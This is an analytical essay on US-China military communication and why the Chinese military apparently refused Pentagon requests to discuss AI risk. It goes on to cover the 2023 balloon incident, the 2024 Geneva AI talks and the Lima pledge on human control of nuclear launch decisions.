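The two sides disagreed about whom Austin should call. Xu ranked second only to Xi in the military chain of command and, unlike the defence minister, General Wei Fenghe, sat on the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about 25 people. A US official quoted in American Foreign Policy Council's *Beijing Rebuffs Pentagon Requests for Austin-Xu Talks* said that "the appropriate counterpart is the vice-chair of the Central Military Commission". Xu's 2018 meeting with an earlier defence secretary, James Mattis, provided a precedent.

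Chinese military experts told Global Times that a defence secretary's counterpart was the defence minister. A Chinese source made the same complaint to Chan in *China rejected Lloyd Austin's phone calls*, which describes Austin's request for Xu as a diplomatic faux pas. The defence minister was Austin's counterpart by title, but Xu was the better match in power because the defence minister commands no troops.

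Protocol may not have been the real obstacle. Haenle found the silence puzzling because the two governments had just settled another protocol dispute before deputy-level diplomats met in Tianjin in July. Austin and Wei might have met in Singapore that June, at a defence forum both planned to attend, but the organisers cancelled it because of COVID-19.

There is no sign that Austin's requests involved AI. His officials wanted a first conversation, mainly about preventing accidents and handling emergencies, and didn't get one. The three refusals that the Financial Times reported are therefore separate from the two that Allen disclosed, although in both cases the Pentagon asked and the PLA declined. Reuters' 2023 article *China's snub of US military leader highlights escalation risk* cites an anonymous senior US defence official who said that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests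 to talk since 2021. That figure is also separate from Allen's because it covers requests for contact of any kind.

### The August call

By August the Pentagon had made some progress at a lower level. On 19 August Michael Chase, the deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, spoke to Major General Huang Xueping, deputy director of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation. They held a secure video conference over the Defence Telephone Link, according to an American official cited in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post carried.

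Chase talked about the Pentagon's priorities, "with a focus on preventing and managing crisis and risk", according to the American readout quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon official holds first talks with Chinese military under Biden*. The readout does not mention AI. The Taliban had taken Kabul four days earlier, and a Chinese source told the South China Morning Post that month that Afghanistan was among the most urgent risks the two militaries had to discuss.

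Kirby confirmed in August that Austin himself had still not spoken to any Chinese counterpart, according to the South China Morning Post's *US defence chief Lloyd Austin has yet to speak with Chinese counterpart*.

### The 16th round, 28 and 29 September

Chase and Huang met by secure video on 28 and 29 September 2021 for the 16th Defense Policy Coordination Talks. They had already held a call in August, though some newspapers described the September talks as the first such contact under President Joe Biden.

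On the first day of the talks, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee why he had twice called his Chinese counterpart in the last months of the Trump administration. He said there had been significant intelligence that China feared an American attack, according to The Diplomat's *China, US Hold Military Talks Amid Strained Ties*. He made the calls, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021, to reassure the Chinese. So within the previous year the PLA had apparently come to fear a surprise attack that nobody was planning, without a faulty AI system contributing to that fear.

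The American account of the September talks, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of U.S. - PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks*, runs to three short paragraphs. In it, the spokesman Martin Meiners described a "frank, in-depth, and open discussion on a range of issues" affecting defence relations, but did not list the issues. He said that both sides had reaffirmed that they would keep channels open, and that the Americans had stressed their commitment to principles they shared with allies in the region.

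Wu Qian, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, gave the Chinese account at a press conference on 30 September. He said the two sides had exchanged views on relations between the countries and the militaries, and on "issues of common concern". He did not list the issues either, but he was much harsher about the relationship. In an English transcript quoted in The Washington Times (2021), he blamed "constant U.S. provocations and containment against China" for its difficulties. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military urges US to 'correct mistakes' to improve defence ties* also quotes him as saying that the two militaries had "maintained communication throughout". CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, used the friendlier part of his remarks for its headline, *China welcomes communication, cooperation with U.S. military* (2021).

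Neither the American readout nor the published quotations from Wu mention AI. This is very weak evidence about whether Huang refused to discuss it, because a summary of the discussion would have left AI out whether Chase had proposed the subject and been refused or had never proposed it. The Pentagon also had a reason to leave out a refusal, since it was presenting the meeting as proof that the two sides could keep talking.

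Outsiders did not know the agenda. Tang Xiaoyang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University, thought a key item would have been AUKUS, the two-week-old agreement under which the United States and Britain would help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Wu attacked the agreement at the same press conference.

The PLA was already familiar with military AI by then, so if Huang did refuse to discuss it that autumn, unfamiliarity was not the reason. On 25 September, three days before the talks, experts from two PLA universities joined a seminar on AI and international security at Tsinghua, according to CISS (2021), the university centre that hosted it. Chinese and American experts held the fifth round of an unofficial dialogue on the same subject on 30 October.

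### What Allen disclosed

The public evidence that China refused to discuss AI comes from Allen's commentary. He wrote that the Pentagon twice asked for a dialogue on reducing AI risk while he was at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and that "both times the Chinese military refused to allow the topic on the agenda". He did not identify the meetings, dates or officials, or say exactly what the Pentagon had proposed to discuss. The proposal could have been anything from a general exchange about accidents to questions about how the PLA tests its software. It may have been narrow, because Congress has restricted military exchanges with China since 2000 to keep the PLA from learning how to fight better.

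Allen mentions an agenda, so both sides must have been arranging a meeting. He also implies that the Pentagon made its requests through formal channels, since he explains that nearly everything the United States tells China through them is unclassified. The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, so both requests fall between then and the spring of 2022.

He adds that China's public calls for dialogue on military AI continued "even after the PLA's multiple refusals". The latest Chinese call he cites is a Global Times article of November 2021. If he meant that article, both refusals came before it. But he could have meant later statements, such as the position paper China submitted to the United Nations that December.

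The Pentagon had at least four official contacts in that period at which it could have raised AI. Two were rounds of the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. When the talks resumed in Washington in 2024, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* dated the last round to September 2021 and the last in-person round to January 2020. Another contact was a meeting on crisis management in autumn 2020. Haenle wrote in August 2021 that defence officials had not met on that subject for more than nine months.

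| Contact | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks, January 2020 | A formal meeting on defence policy in general | More than a year before the commission's recommendation |
| Crisis-management meeting, autumn 2020 | AI accidents would have suited the subject | Also before the recommendation |
| Chase-Huang video call, August 2021 | Chase's theme was crisis and risk | Seems to have been a first contact, perhaps with no negotiated agenda |
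| 16th Defense Policy Coordination Talks, September 2021 | A formal meeting, six months after the recommendation | No participant has linked it to AI in public |

The two rounds of the Defense Policy Coordination Talks fit Allen's "twice", but the commission's report makes a refusal in January 2020 somewhat harder to believe. The commission had consulted government agencies, and in March 2021 it wrote that Chinese interest in formal talks on military AI was growing. That would have been odd to write if the PLA had already refused to discuss the subject with the Pentagon. The commission may not have known about a refusal, or may have thought that one refusal was not conclusive. But if it was well informed, both refusals probably came after its report, and the September talks are the most likely occasion for at least one of them.

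This is still an inference from the dates. The Pentagon could also have raised AI in correspondence about a meeting that never took place, which would have left no readout. It is reasonable to think that the PLA refused to discuss AI in 2021, but the evidence does not establish it.

### How far to trust the account

Allen was in a good position to know. *Gregory C. Allen* (2023), a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, credits him with overseeing the Pentagon's AI strategy and leading frequent diplomatic engagements. He made a specific claim under his own name soon after leaving the Pentagon, when former colleagues could easily have contradicted him. He said the facts were unclassified, so they could have done so without revealing secrets. No American official appears to have publicly disputed the claim.

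But Allen does not say that he made the requests himself or was present when the PLA answered. Chase's office, not the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, ran the September talks with the PLA, so Allen may have learned of the answers from colleagues. He also wanted foreign governments and scholars to stop praising China for its public calls for dialogue, and his commentary ends by stating that "China is the one refusing to talk". With that aim, he might have described an evasive reply, or a suggestion to leave AI for another meeting, as a refusal. His loose paraphrase of the commission's recommendation is another small reason to be careful with his wording.

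His main claim is probably true. The PLA was turning down many American requests at the time, including far less sensitive ones, and an official in his job would be unlikely to invent two exchanges that other people had taken part in.

No second witness has confirmed the claim, however. Allen wrote in 2022 that the US government had not publicly acknowledged the refusals, and it does not seem to have done so since.

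There appears to be no Chinese response to Allen either. The Chinese defence ministry did comment on American requests for contact in 2021, when its spokesman Tan Kefei said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while building up its forces in the region. His statement came a year before Allen's commentary and neither confirmed nor denied that China had refused to discuss AI.

Later American accounts of diplomacy on military AI tend to begin after the refusals. When Stokes reviewed the subject for a congressional commission in February 2024, his earliest example of direct talks was the meeting between Biden and Xi in November 2023. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which he wrote with his colleague Daniel Remler, goes back only to the nuclear pledge of 2024 and the year of diplomacy before it. Both pieces are mainly about what to do next, so their silence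 on the refusals is not evidence against Allen's account. No later publication seems to add a date, a forum or another source to that account.

The question should be possible to settle. The two sides presumably exchanged draft agendas before the September talks. If Allen is right that such exchanges are unclassified, a freedom of information request might produce the American copies. Chase could also say whether he proposed AI to Huang as a topic.

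## Why the Chinese military may have declined

Without a Chinese response to Gregory Allen's account, any explanation of the refusals depends on indirect evidence. Most of this evidence comes from defence ministry statements about military contact in general and articles by Chinese scholars and retired officers. Much of it dates from after the refusals, and some of it concerns hotlines or nuclear weapons rather than AI. Five explanations are consistent with this evidence, and more than one may be true.

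### Reputation at no cost

Allen argues in his CSIS commentary that China had little to gain by taking part. It was already earning a reputation for responsibility by calling for dialogue, and the United States published so much about its efforts to make military AI safe that the PLA would have learned little more from a meeting.

China has made such calls. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general (not the Allen connected with the refusals), urged the two countries to start official discussions on AI norms. In November 2023 the defence ministry's spokesman Wu Qian asked major countries to be prudent with military AI and said China was ready to strengthen exchanges on it (Geopolitechs, *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*). In March 2026 another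 spokesman, Jiang Bin, called for human control of all AI weapons (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted use of their AI, so his statement also made the United States look reckless.

Two scholars at the PLA's National Defense University, Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, wrote in 2017 that early proposals for crisis agreements were "more about preserving self-image and gaining favorable international public opinion". The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes this as evidence of China's motives. But the title of their article also refers to nuclear trust between the United States and Russia, so they may have been describing those two countries rather than China.

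The public calls and the private refusals may reflect a disagreement within China, although Allen treats them as the conduct of a single actor. Fu and Zhou Bo both wanted the two countries to reduce the risks of military AI, and Zhou wrote in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* (2021) that "the sooner this is done, the better". But Fu was a diplomat and Zhou had by then retired from the PLA, so neither could put anything on the PLA's agenda.

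Allen's account implies that China will keep to public forums until avoiding private talks becomes embarrassing. In Mishra's *China: Nuclear Crisis Communications and Risk Reduction* (2024), Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says instead that China uses multilateral meetings for publicity and bilateral channels for substantive private exchanges. If so, its speeches at the United Nations are poor evidence that it has no use for private talks.

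### Secrecy and weakness

Openness may also harm the weaker side more. If both militaries explained how their target-recognition software fails in bad weather, the stronger one would still have its larger forces, but the weaker one would have told its opponent when to attack.

Several Chinese scholars make similar arguments about military talks in general. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) cites Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that China finds it harder to negotiate as openly as the United States and the Soviet Union did, because those two were roughly balanced and China is in a weaker position. It also cites Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who argues that Beijing puts building its ability to retaliate, and keeping it secret, ahead of reassurance.

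The argument is strongest for nuclear forces. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Qi Haotian warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons before they were destroyed. A military with that fear would be reluctant to describe how its warning and command systems use AI.

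Weakness alone is a poor explanation for the PLA's refusal. Zhou called for early work on AI risk in the same article in which he wrote that the PLA "lags far behind" the American military. In 2021 Haenle observed that the PLA increasingly preferred deterrence to dialogue as its generals became more confident that their missiles could destroy American ships and aircraft. If weakness had kept the PLA quiet, greater strength should have made it more willing to talk. Secrecy is a better explanation, because a military that deters by keeping its opponent uncertain has a reason to stay opaque however strong it is.

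A secretive PLA would probably accept general principles and rules for contacting the other side, but avoid discussing its own systems, tests and failures. Zhao expected Chinese leaders to accept a principle such as keeping AI out of nuclear authorisation before they would discuss operational detail. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, similarly recommended in the 2026 collection building on principles the two countries already shared "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". He thought mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities would be hard to achieve in the near term.

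### Military contact as leverage

The Chinese defence ministry presents military contact as conditional on American behaviour. At the press conference after the September 2021 talks, Wu said that China would develop military ties only if the United States did not violate its "sovereignty, dignity and core interests", according to The Washington Times. South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US* reports that in August 2023 he listed the obstacles as American military aid to Taiwan, ship and aircraft missions near China, and sanctions on the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu. He said the Americans should not expect the PLA to keep communicating "as if nothing had happened".

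In an article quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure". By contrast, Zhang Xiaogang, a spokesman for China's defense ministry, said in December 2024 that the United States alone had created the difficulties between the militaries, according to Xinhua's *Beijing: China-US military exchanges not political show* (2024).

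The two sides also disagree about what such talks are for. The Americans want to make encounters safer, while the Chinese want the encounters to stop, a situation Zhou calls a "Catch-22". Chinese officials have taken a similar position on nuclear weapons. Zhao (2024) reports that they told the Americans the two countries should first stabilise their political relationship.

If Beijing was withholding contact for political reasons, the refusals should coincide with political disputes and affect every subject. Lloyd Austin's unsuccessful attempts to call in 2021 fit that pattern, but Allen's account fits it much less well. A government that wants to show displeasure would more naturally cancel a meeting than attend and remove one item from the agenda. The PLA could have been limiting subjects for political reasons, giving the Americans a meeting but not the topic they wanted, but there is no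 direct evidence of that.

### Officers without a mandate

The officers who received the request may have had no authority to accept it. Freeman and McFarland write that junior Chinese officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk being accused of foreign influence, so nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a position. The Diplomat (2025) urges Chinese leaders to let officials engage "without fear of retribution", which implies that officials risk retribution. According to the Jamestown Foundation, even an ordinary hotline call goes through several stages of approval, with 48 hours allowed for a response. Talks on military AI would probably have needed approval from more than one part of the PLA, because the subject involves weapons research, cyber operations and nuclear command.

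A shortage of technical staff is a less likely explanation. Fu recounts that at unofficial talks in 2019 and 2020, the Chinese participants proposed sorting weapons into five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. So China had people who could discuss the subject, though it may not have wanted to send them to an official meeting. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that the United States sent leading technical experts to the 2024 AI talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. China probably chose to send diplomats even though it had experts available.

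Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, gave some support to the mandate explanation in January 2025. Xiao said in the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that government might not be ready to discuss the issue very directly, so scholars should do preparatory work.

If working-level officials refused because they lacked a mandate, they should stop refusing once Xi Jinping approves the subject for discussion. But this explanation is incomplete because it leaves open why he had not already approved it.

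### Chips and American motives

Beijing may also have seen the offer as a way to slow China's military AI while Washington restricted its access to advanced chips. Sun said in November 2025 that it was "hard to imagine" China cooperating closely on AI governance under American hardware restrictions, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) translates a comment by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who objected to "being folded passively" into rules that the United States alone had defined.

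Hu Bo argues that major powers in crisis management want to prevent incidents but also to limit "the adversary at the lowest cost". A Chinese strategist who shares this view might have suspected that an American offer to discuss safety was also meant to limit China. Geopolitechs describes a common Chinese view that the United States promotes arms control for autonomous weapons while militarising AI as fast as it can, and might later abandon any treaty. In 2024, an anonymous senior PLA officer made the same complaint about the speed of American militarisation in the South China Morning Post's *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust*.

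The suspicion about chips has some basis. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* argues that restrictions on computing power will also hamper the PLA's use of AI, and presents this as a reason to keep them.

The timing casts doubt on export controls as an explanation. The United States imposed its broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, after Allen had disclosed the refusals. It had taken narrower steps earlier, restricting exports to the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020 and to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021. Those steps could have made the PLA wary, but the clearest Chinese statements linking chips to AI talks date from 2024 and later.

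If chip controls were the deciding factor, one would expect China to refuse to discuss AI until the United States relaxed them, or to demand relief as a condition of taking part.

### How serious was the American offer?

The offer itself may have been weak, although all five explanations place the cause in Beijing. The Pentagon has not published the offer. The limits set by Congress left American officers little freedom to describe how their own forces fight, so the PLA could reasonably have expected them to ask many questions and answer few.

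The two sides also had no agreed vocabulary. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, told the Brookings Institution event that the lack of shared definitions had hampered unofficial AI talks from early on. The experts in those talks did not publish a joint glossary until August 2024, so officials in 2021 would have had to start without one.

If one of the requests came in 2019 or 2020, Chinese officials had another reason to doubt American commitment. According to Haenle, the Trump administration had abandoned the Security and Diplomatic Dialogue, a high-level forum, in 2019, only two years after the two governments set it up. In early 2024, Magnier also reported in *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* that both countries feared that limiting their own capabilities would give the other an advantage.

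It is also unclear how much the Pentagon cared about the subject. When Austin met the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in Singapore a few weeks after the 2024 AI talks, they did not discuss military AI, according to the South China Morning Post. Some observers thought Taiwan and the South China Sea were more pressing. The Americans may have proposed discussing AI and been refused again, but there is no report that they did.

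These doubts make the PLA's refusal easier to understand, but they do not show that the Americans were insincere. Even a modest, poorly prepared offer could have led to a useful first conversation, and the PLA could have asked for a better offer.

### The test of 2024 and 2026

China accepted civilian AI talks in 2024 and again in 2026, and its military agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. These decisions weaken the explanation based on chip controls more than they weaken the other explanations. The controls of October 2022 were still in force in May 2024, and Chinese officials complained about them but attended the talks in Geneva that month anyway. The 2026 talks are weaker evidence because Washington had by then relaxed its policy somewhat. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the United States had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by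 about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, although Domino Theory notes that it kept tighter controls on more advanced designs. Chip controls evidently make AI talks harder, but China has not made their removal a condition for attending.

Allen's explanation also looks weaker. If China got all the credit it wanted by calling for dialogue, it had little reason to send anyone to Geneva. The publicity from summit agreements could explain why it did, but then the same motive would explain both refusing and accepting talks, and wouldn't help predict which China will do.

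The political explanation fits the timing well, since the 2024 talks followed a summit in November 2023 and the 2026 agreements came out of that year's summits. It explains November 2024 less well, because Beijing was willing to make a statement about military AI while it was withholding military contact. Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use that month, but Dong declined to meet Austin, and the defence ministry said that such a meeting needed a suitable atmosphere, according to Global Times.

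That month also fits the mandate explanation, because the commitment came from the one person who could give it. China's Ministry of National Defense presented the crisis talks of November 2026 as a way to carry out the presidents' consensus, which fits the explanation too. The officers who could not discuss a new subject in 2021 probably needed a decision from Xi, whatever his reasons for not having made one.

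The talks and agreements China has accepted do little to weaken secrecy as an explanation for the refusal, because none of them requires the PLA to reveal much. Civilian talks can leave out the PLA's weapons, the nuclear pledge is a statement of principle, and a crisis memorandum can set out how officers contact each other without describing what their software does. There is still no public sign that the PLA has agreed to discuss failures of its own AI.

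Chinese experts disagree about whether official AI talks should cover military uses. Zhang Tuosheng, who sits on the academic committee of Sun's centre at Tsinghua, said in November 2025 that military applications should be an important part of the official dialogue, according to The Star. Seven months later, Sun advised against rushing into substantive military talks. If the PLA now agrees to discuss AI accidents, the main obstacle in 2021 was probably political relations or the lack of a mandate. If it keeps refusing while the presidents meet regularly and its officers talk to the Pentagon about crises, secrecy will be the more likely reason.

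## Suspension, the Geneva meeting and the nuclear pledge, 2022 to 2024

A few months after Gregory Allen disclosed the refusals, China cancelled the regular meetings at which the Pentagon might have raised AI again. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan at the start of August 2022. Beijing considers the island part of China, and on 5 August it responded with the eight measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). It cancelled three military contacts: a talk between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings. It only suspended the other five contacts, which were civilian and ranged from drug enforcement to climate change.

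A theatre commander runs all of a country's forces in one region, so a line between two of them would be valuable in a crisis. But China had little contact at this level to cancel. *ITOW* (2022), from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, translates the item as a single phone call. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific until May 2024, said he had tried for three years to get a meeting with his Chinese counterpart, according to CBS News' *U.S. and Chinese military commanders hold rare phone call to avoid miscalculation* (2024).

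The countermeasures did not cover contact between the defence chiefs. Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, met in Cambodia that November, so the Pentagon still had a senior Chinese contact at the start of 2023.

### The balloon

On 28 January 2023 a Chinese balloon entered American airspace, and US forces shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. "Immediately after taking action", the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei, according to a statement by its spokesman, Pat Ryder, in the South China Morning Post. China declined, and Ryder announced the refusal on 7 February.

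On 9 February the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, explained the refusal by saying that the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue" when it used force against a civilian airship, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023). The Pentagon said it had made the request because open lines of communication help to manage the relationship responsibly.

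The Americans requested the call after shooting down the balloon. Wei could no longer influence that decision and may have expected only to hear it justified. The Pentagon wanted to limit the damage, and Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* describes its later regret at losing a chance to talk before the affair became a diplomatic row. Washington had also withheld contact to show displeasure when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing after the balloon appeared. Postponing a visit is less dangerous than declining a call on the day of a shootdown, but the two governments were behaving more alike than the American complaints suggested.

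The balloon is also the closest recorded case to the kind of incident that worries people about military AI, because it was uncrewed and its owner said it had gone astray. Beijing called it a weather balloon that "force majeure", meaning circumstances outside its control, had pushed off course. A State Department official replied that photographs from U-2 aircraft showed equipment that could collect signals intelligence and did not belong on a weather balloon. Both governments could have been partly right, because a surveillance balloon can also drift off course. Wei might have admitted this in private, but Austin could not have checked his account of the balloon's route.

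### Woodside

Xi Jinping restored the military contacts when he met Joe Biden at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, 15 months after China had cancelled them. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two welcomed the return of high-level military communication, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings, and theatre commanders were to speak by telephone. Most of these contacts had existed before Pelosi's trip. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), adds that they would resume "on the basis of equality and respect", a condition that would let Beijing stop them again whenever it felt that respect was lacking.

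The presidents dealt with AI separately. In the American account, they affirmed the need "to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the governments. The Chinese account lists government talks on AI and a working group on drugs as areas for more cooperation, and does not use the word "risk" to describe the AI talks. Neither account includes the militaries in those talks, so the two leaders had not agreed that the PLA would discuss AI.

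### The Geneva meeting

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the US delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China, according to a translation of the Chinese readout by Geopolitechs (2024).

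The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names no defence official on either side. It lists American delegates from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese delegates from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the office that runs the Party's foreign policy. The statement introduces the Chinese bodies with "including", so a PLA officer could have attended, but there is no report of one.

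The Geneva meeting probably did not focus on military AI, although *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes it as having "focused on AI military applications". A meeting with that focus would surely have included someone from the Pentagon, and the American statement describes an exchange about AI safety and risk management in general. The delegates may well still have touched on military uses.

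The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but their statement gives no examples. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that they may have meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese complained about American "restrictions and pressure" on their AI industry, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The Chinese also tried to reverse limits on technology transfers and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus's *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Americans were unlikely to agree to either, because they had imposed the limits to keep advanced technology from the PLA.

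The day before the meeting, *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024) reported that officials and experts did not expect pledges of cooperation. The delegations produced no joint statement or project. Both governments still called the discussion constructive and later agreed to hold a second round, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

Later assessments were harsher. In May 2026 Zhao wrote that Geneva had failed to deliver meaningful progress and that former American officials were among those sceptical of official AI talks. That September, in an NPR interview by Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon (2026), *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, Center himself explained his doubts about the coming summit between Trump and Xi. MacCarthy and Schonander, who were not at Geneva, give the fullest explanation of what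 went wrong there. Like the Council on Foreign Relations, they blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, which they say made the talk drift from AI risks to politics and trade.

The delegation lists suggest a slightly different explanation. China sent its science and industry ministries, so its delegation probably included people who understood the technology. But they were there to support Yang, whose job was relations with the United States, not AI. Geopolitechs compares the Chinese approach to earlier talks on climate change, which Beijing had treated partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. Chip controls were among the worst sources of friction between the two countries, so they were an obvious topic for Yang to raise. Chhabra and Center had come to discuss safety and security. Sending more engineers would not have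 fixed the problem, because the two governments wanted the meeting for different purposes.

No Chinese delegate seems to have given a public account of the Geneva meeting, so the judgement that it failed is largely American. By China's standard it may have gone reasonably well, because the two governments talked calmly about a sensitive subject and Beijing put its objection to the export controls on the record.

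### The theatre commanders' call

The military contacts agreed at Woodside resumed at very different speeds. Austin spoke to the new defence minister, Dong Jun, in April 2024 and met him in Singapore on 31 May. The theatre commanders did not speak until almost ten months after Woodside, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, held a video call with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command on 9 September (the morning of 10 September in Beijing).

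The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* describes the video call as the first direct talk ever between the two commanders responsible for the South China Sea, but CBS News calls it the first in several years. Both governments presented the call as a result of the Woodside summit. The Chinese defence ministry said it followed the presidents' consensus (Jiang, 2024, *Chinese, US theater commanders hold video call*).

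According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), Paparo told Wu that such conversations clarify intent and reduce the risk of miscalculation. He also objected to several unsafe PLA encounters with American allies and urged the PLA to reconsider its coercive tactics in the South China Sea. The command's account does not mention AI or drones. Wong reported in the South China Morning Post that Wu travelled to a conference in Hawaii later that month and met Paparo in person.

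Wu was in one respect a more useful contact than the defence minister, because he commanded ships and aircraft. If a Chinese drone behaved strangely near an American destroyer, he could find out what it was doing and perhaps order it back. But the call with him took ten months to arrange, so it is poor evidence that he would answer within minutes during an incident. He might also have needed Beijing's permission to answer.

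### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents on 16 November 2024, at a Pacific summit in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that humans must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and they also wanted both countries to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

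China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts. The formal one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but not the one about military AI. A spokesperson's summary published a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both. The omission may mean nothing, since the formal account is mostly about Xi's own remarks. Still, the nuclear sentence was the only commitment on military technology that appeared in every version.

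That sentence does not contain the word AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI in all three documents, so there is little doubt that it was written with AI in mind. Read literally, it would also rule out a launch by software that follows fixed rules, which makes it broader than the headlines suggested.

In most other respects the Lima statement is narrow, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before that decision, sensors detect something, software interprets it, and planners prepare a list of targets and options for the leader. AI could do nearly all of this work without anyone breaking the statement. If Chinese commanders started a nuclear war by ordering a counterattack after a false AI warning, much as in Allen's example, China would still have honoured the statement because humans had decided to launch.

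The presidents also did not define human control. An officer who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control, even if there is no time to question it. A leader could also order in peacetime that missiles launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's soil. The text does not make clear whether that would count as a human decision made in advance or as a launch that nobody controlled.

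The sentence on nuclear weapons does not cover conventional ones. At most, the promise to be prudent and responsible covers a drone that fires on a warship by mistake, and that promise forbids no specific act. This gap also matters for nuclear risk, because radars and command posts can serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An AI system that chose one as a target for a conventional missile might appear to be preparing for a nuclear strike.

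### Why nobody can check it

Human control over nuclear launches cannot be verified by counting objects from space, as each side could do with the other's missile silos during the Cold War. A command system that advises a general to launch could use the same computers, cables and missiles as one that launches by itself, and the two could differ by only a few lines of code or a setting.

Inspectors would have to examine the command system itself. Neither government would allow that, because confirming that a human is in charge takes nearly the same knowledge as cutting that human off. Even if inspectors got in, they would learn only how the software worked that day. They would also have to judge how much time the officers had and whether their training encouraged them to doubt the machine, neither of which the code would show. Five months before Lima, China-US Focus had warned that parallel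 statements by the two governments would be difficult to verify or enforce. A violation might stay hidden even after a launch, because the side under attack could not tell whether a person had given the order.

### Did the statement cost anything?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the statement to reporters in Lima. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he argued that "you need to start somewhere" and that human control of nuclear weapons was a good place. He saw a long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field.

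China's position had changed. In May, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use and that China's military had not, according to Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China first made such a statement in Lima. When a reporter reminded Sullivan that Beijing had recently declined to join a similar statement in Seoul, he would not explain the change, but noted that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside". Unofficial expert groups had helped prepare for the agreement, and Brookings' *From Geneva, AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) credits its own dialogue with Tsinghua University with exploring such issues before governments had settled their positions.

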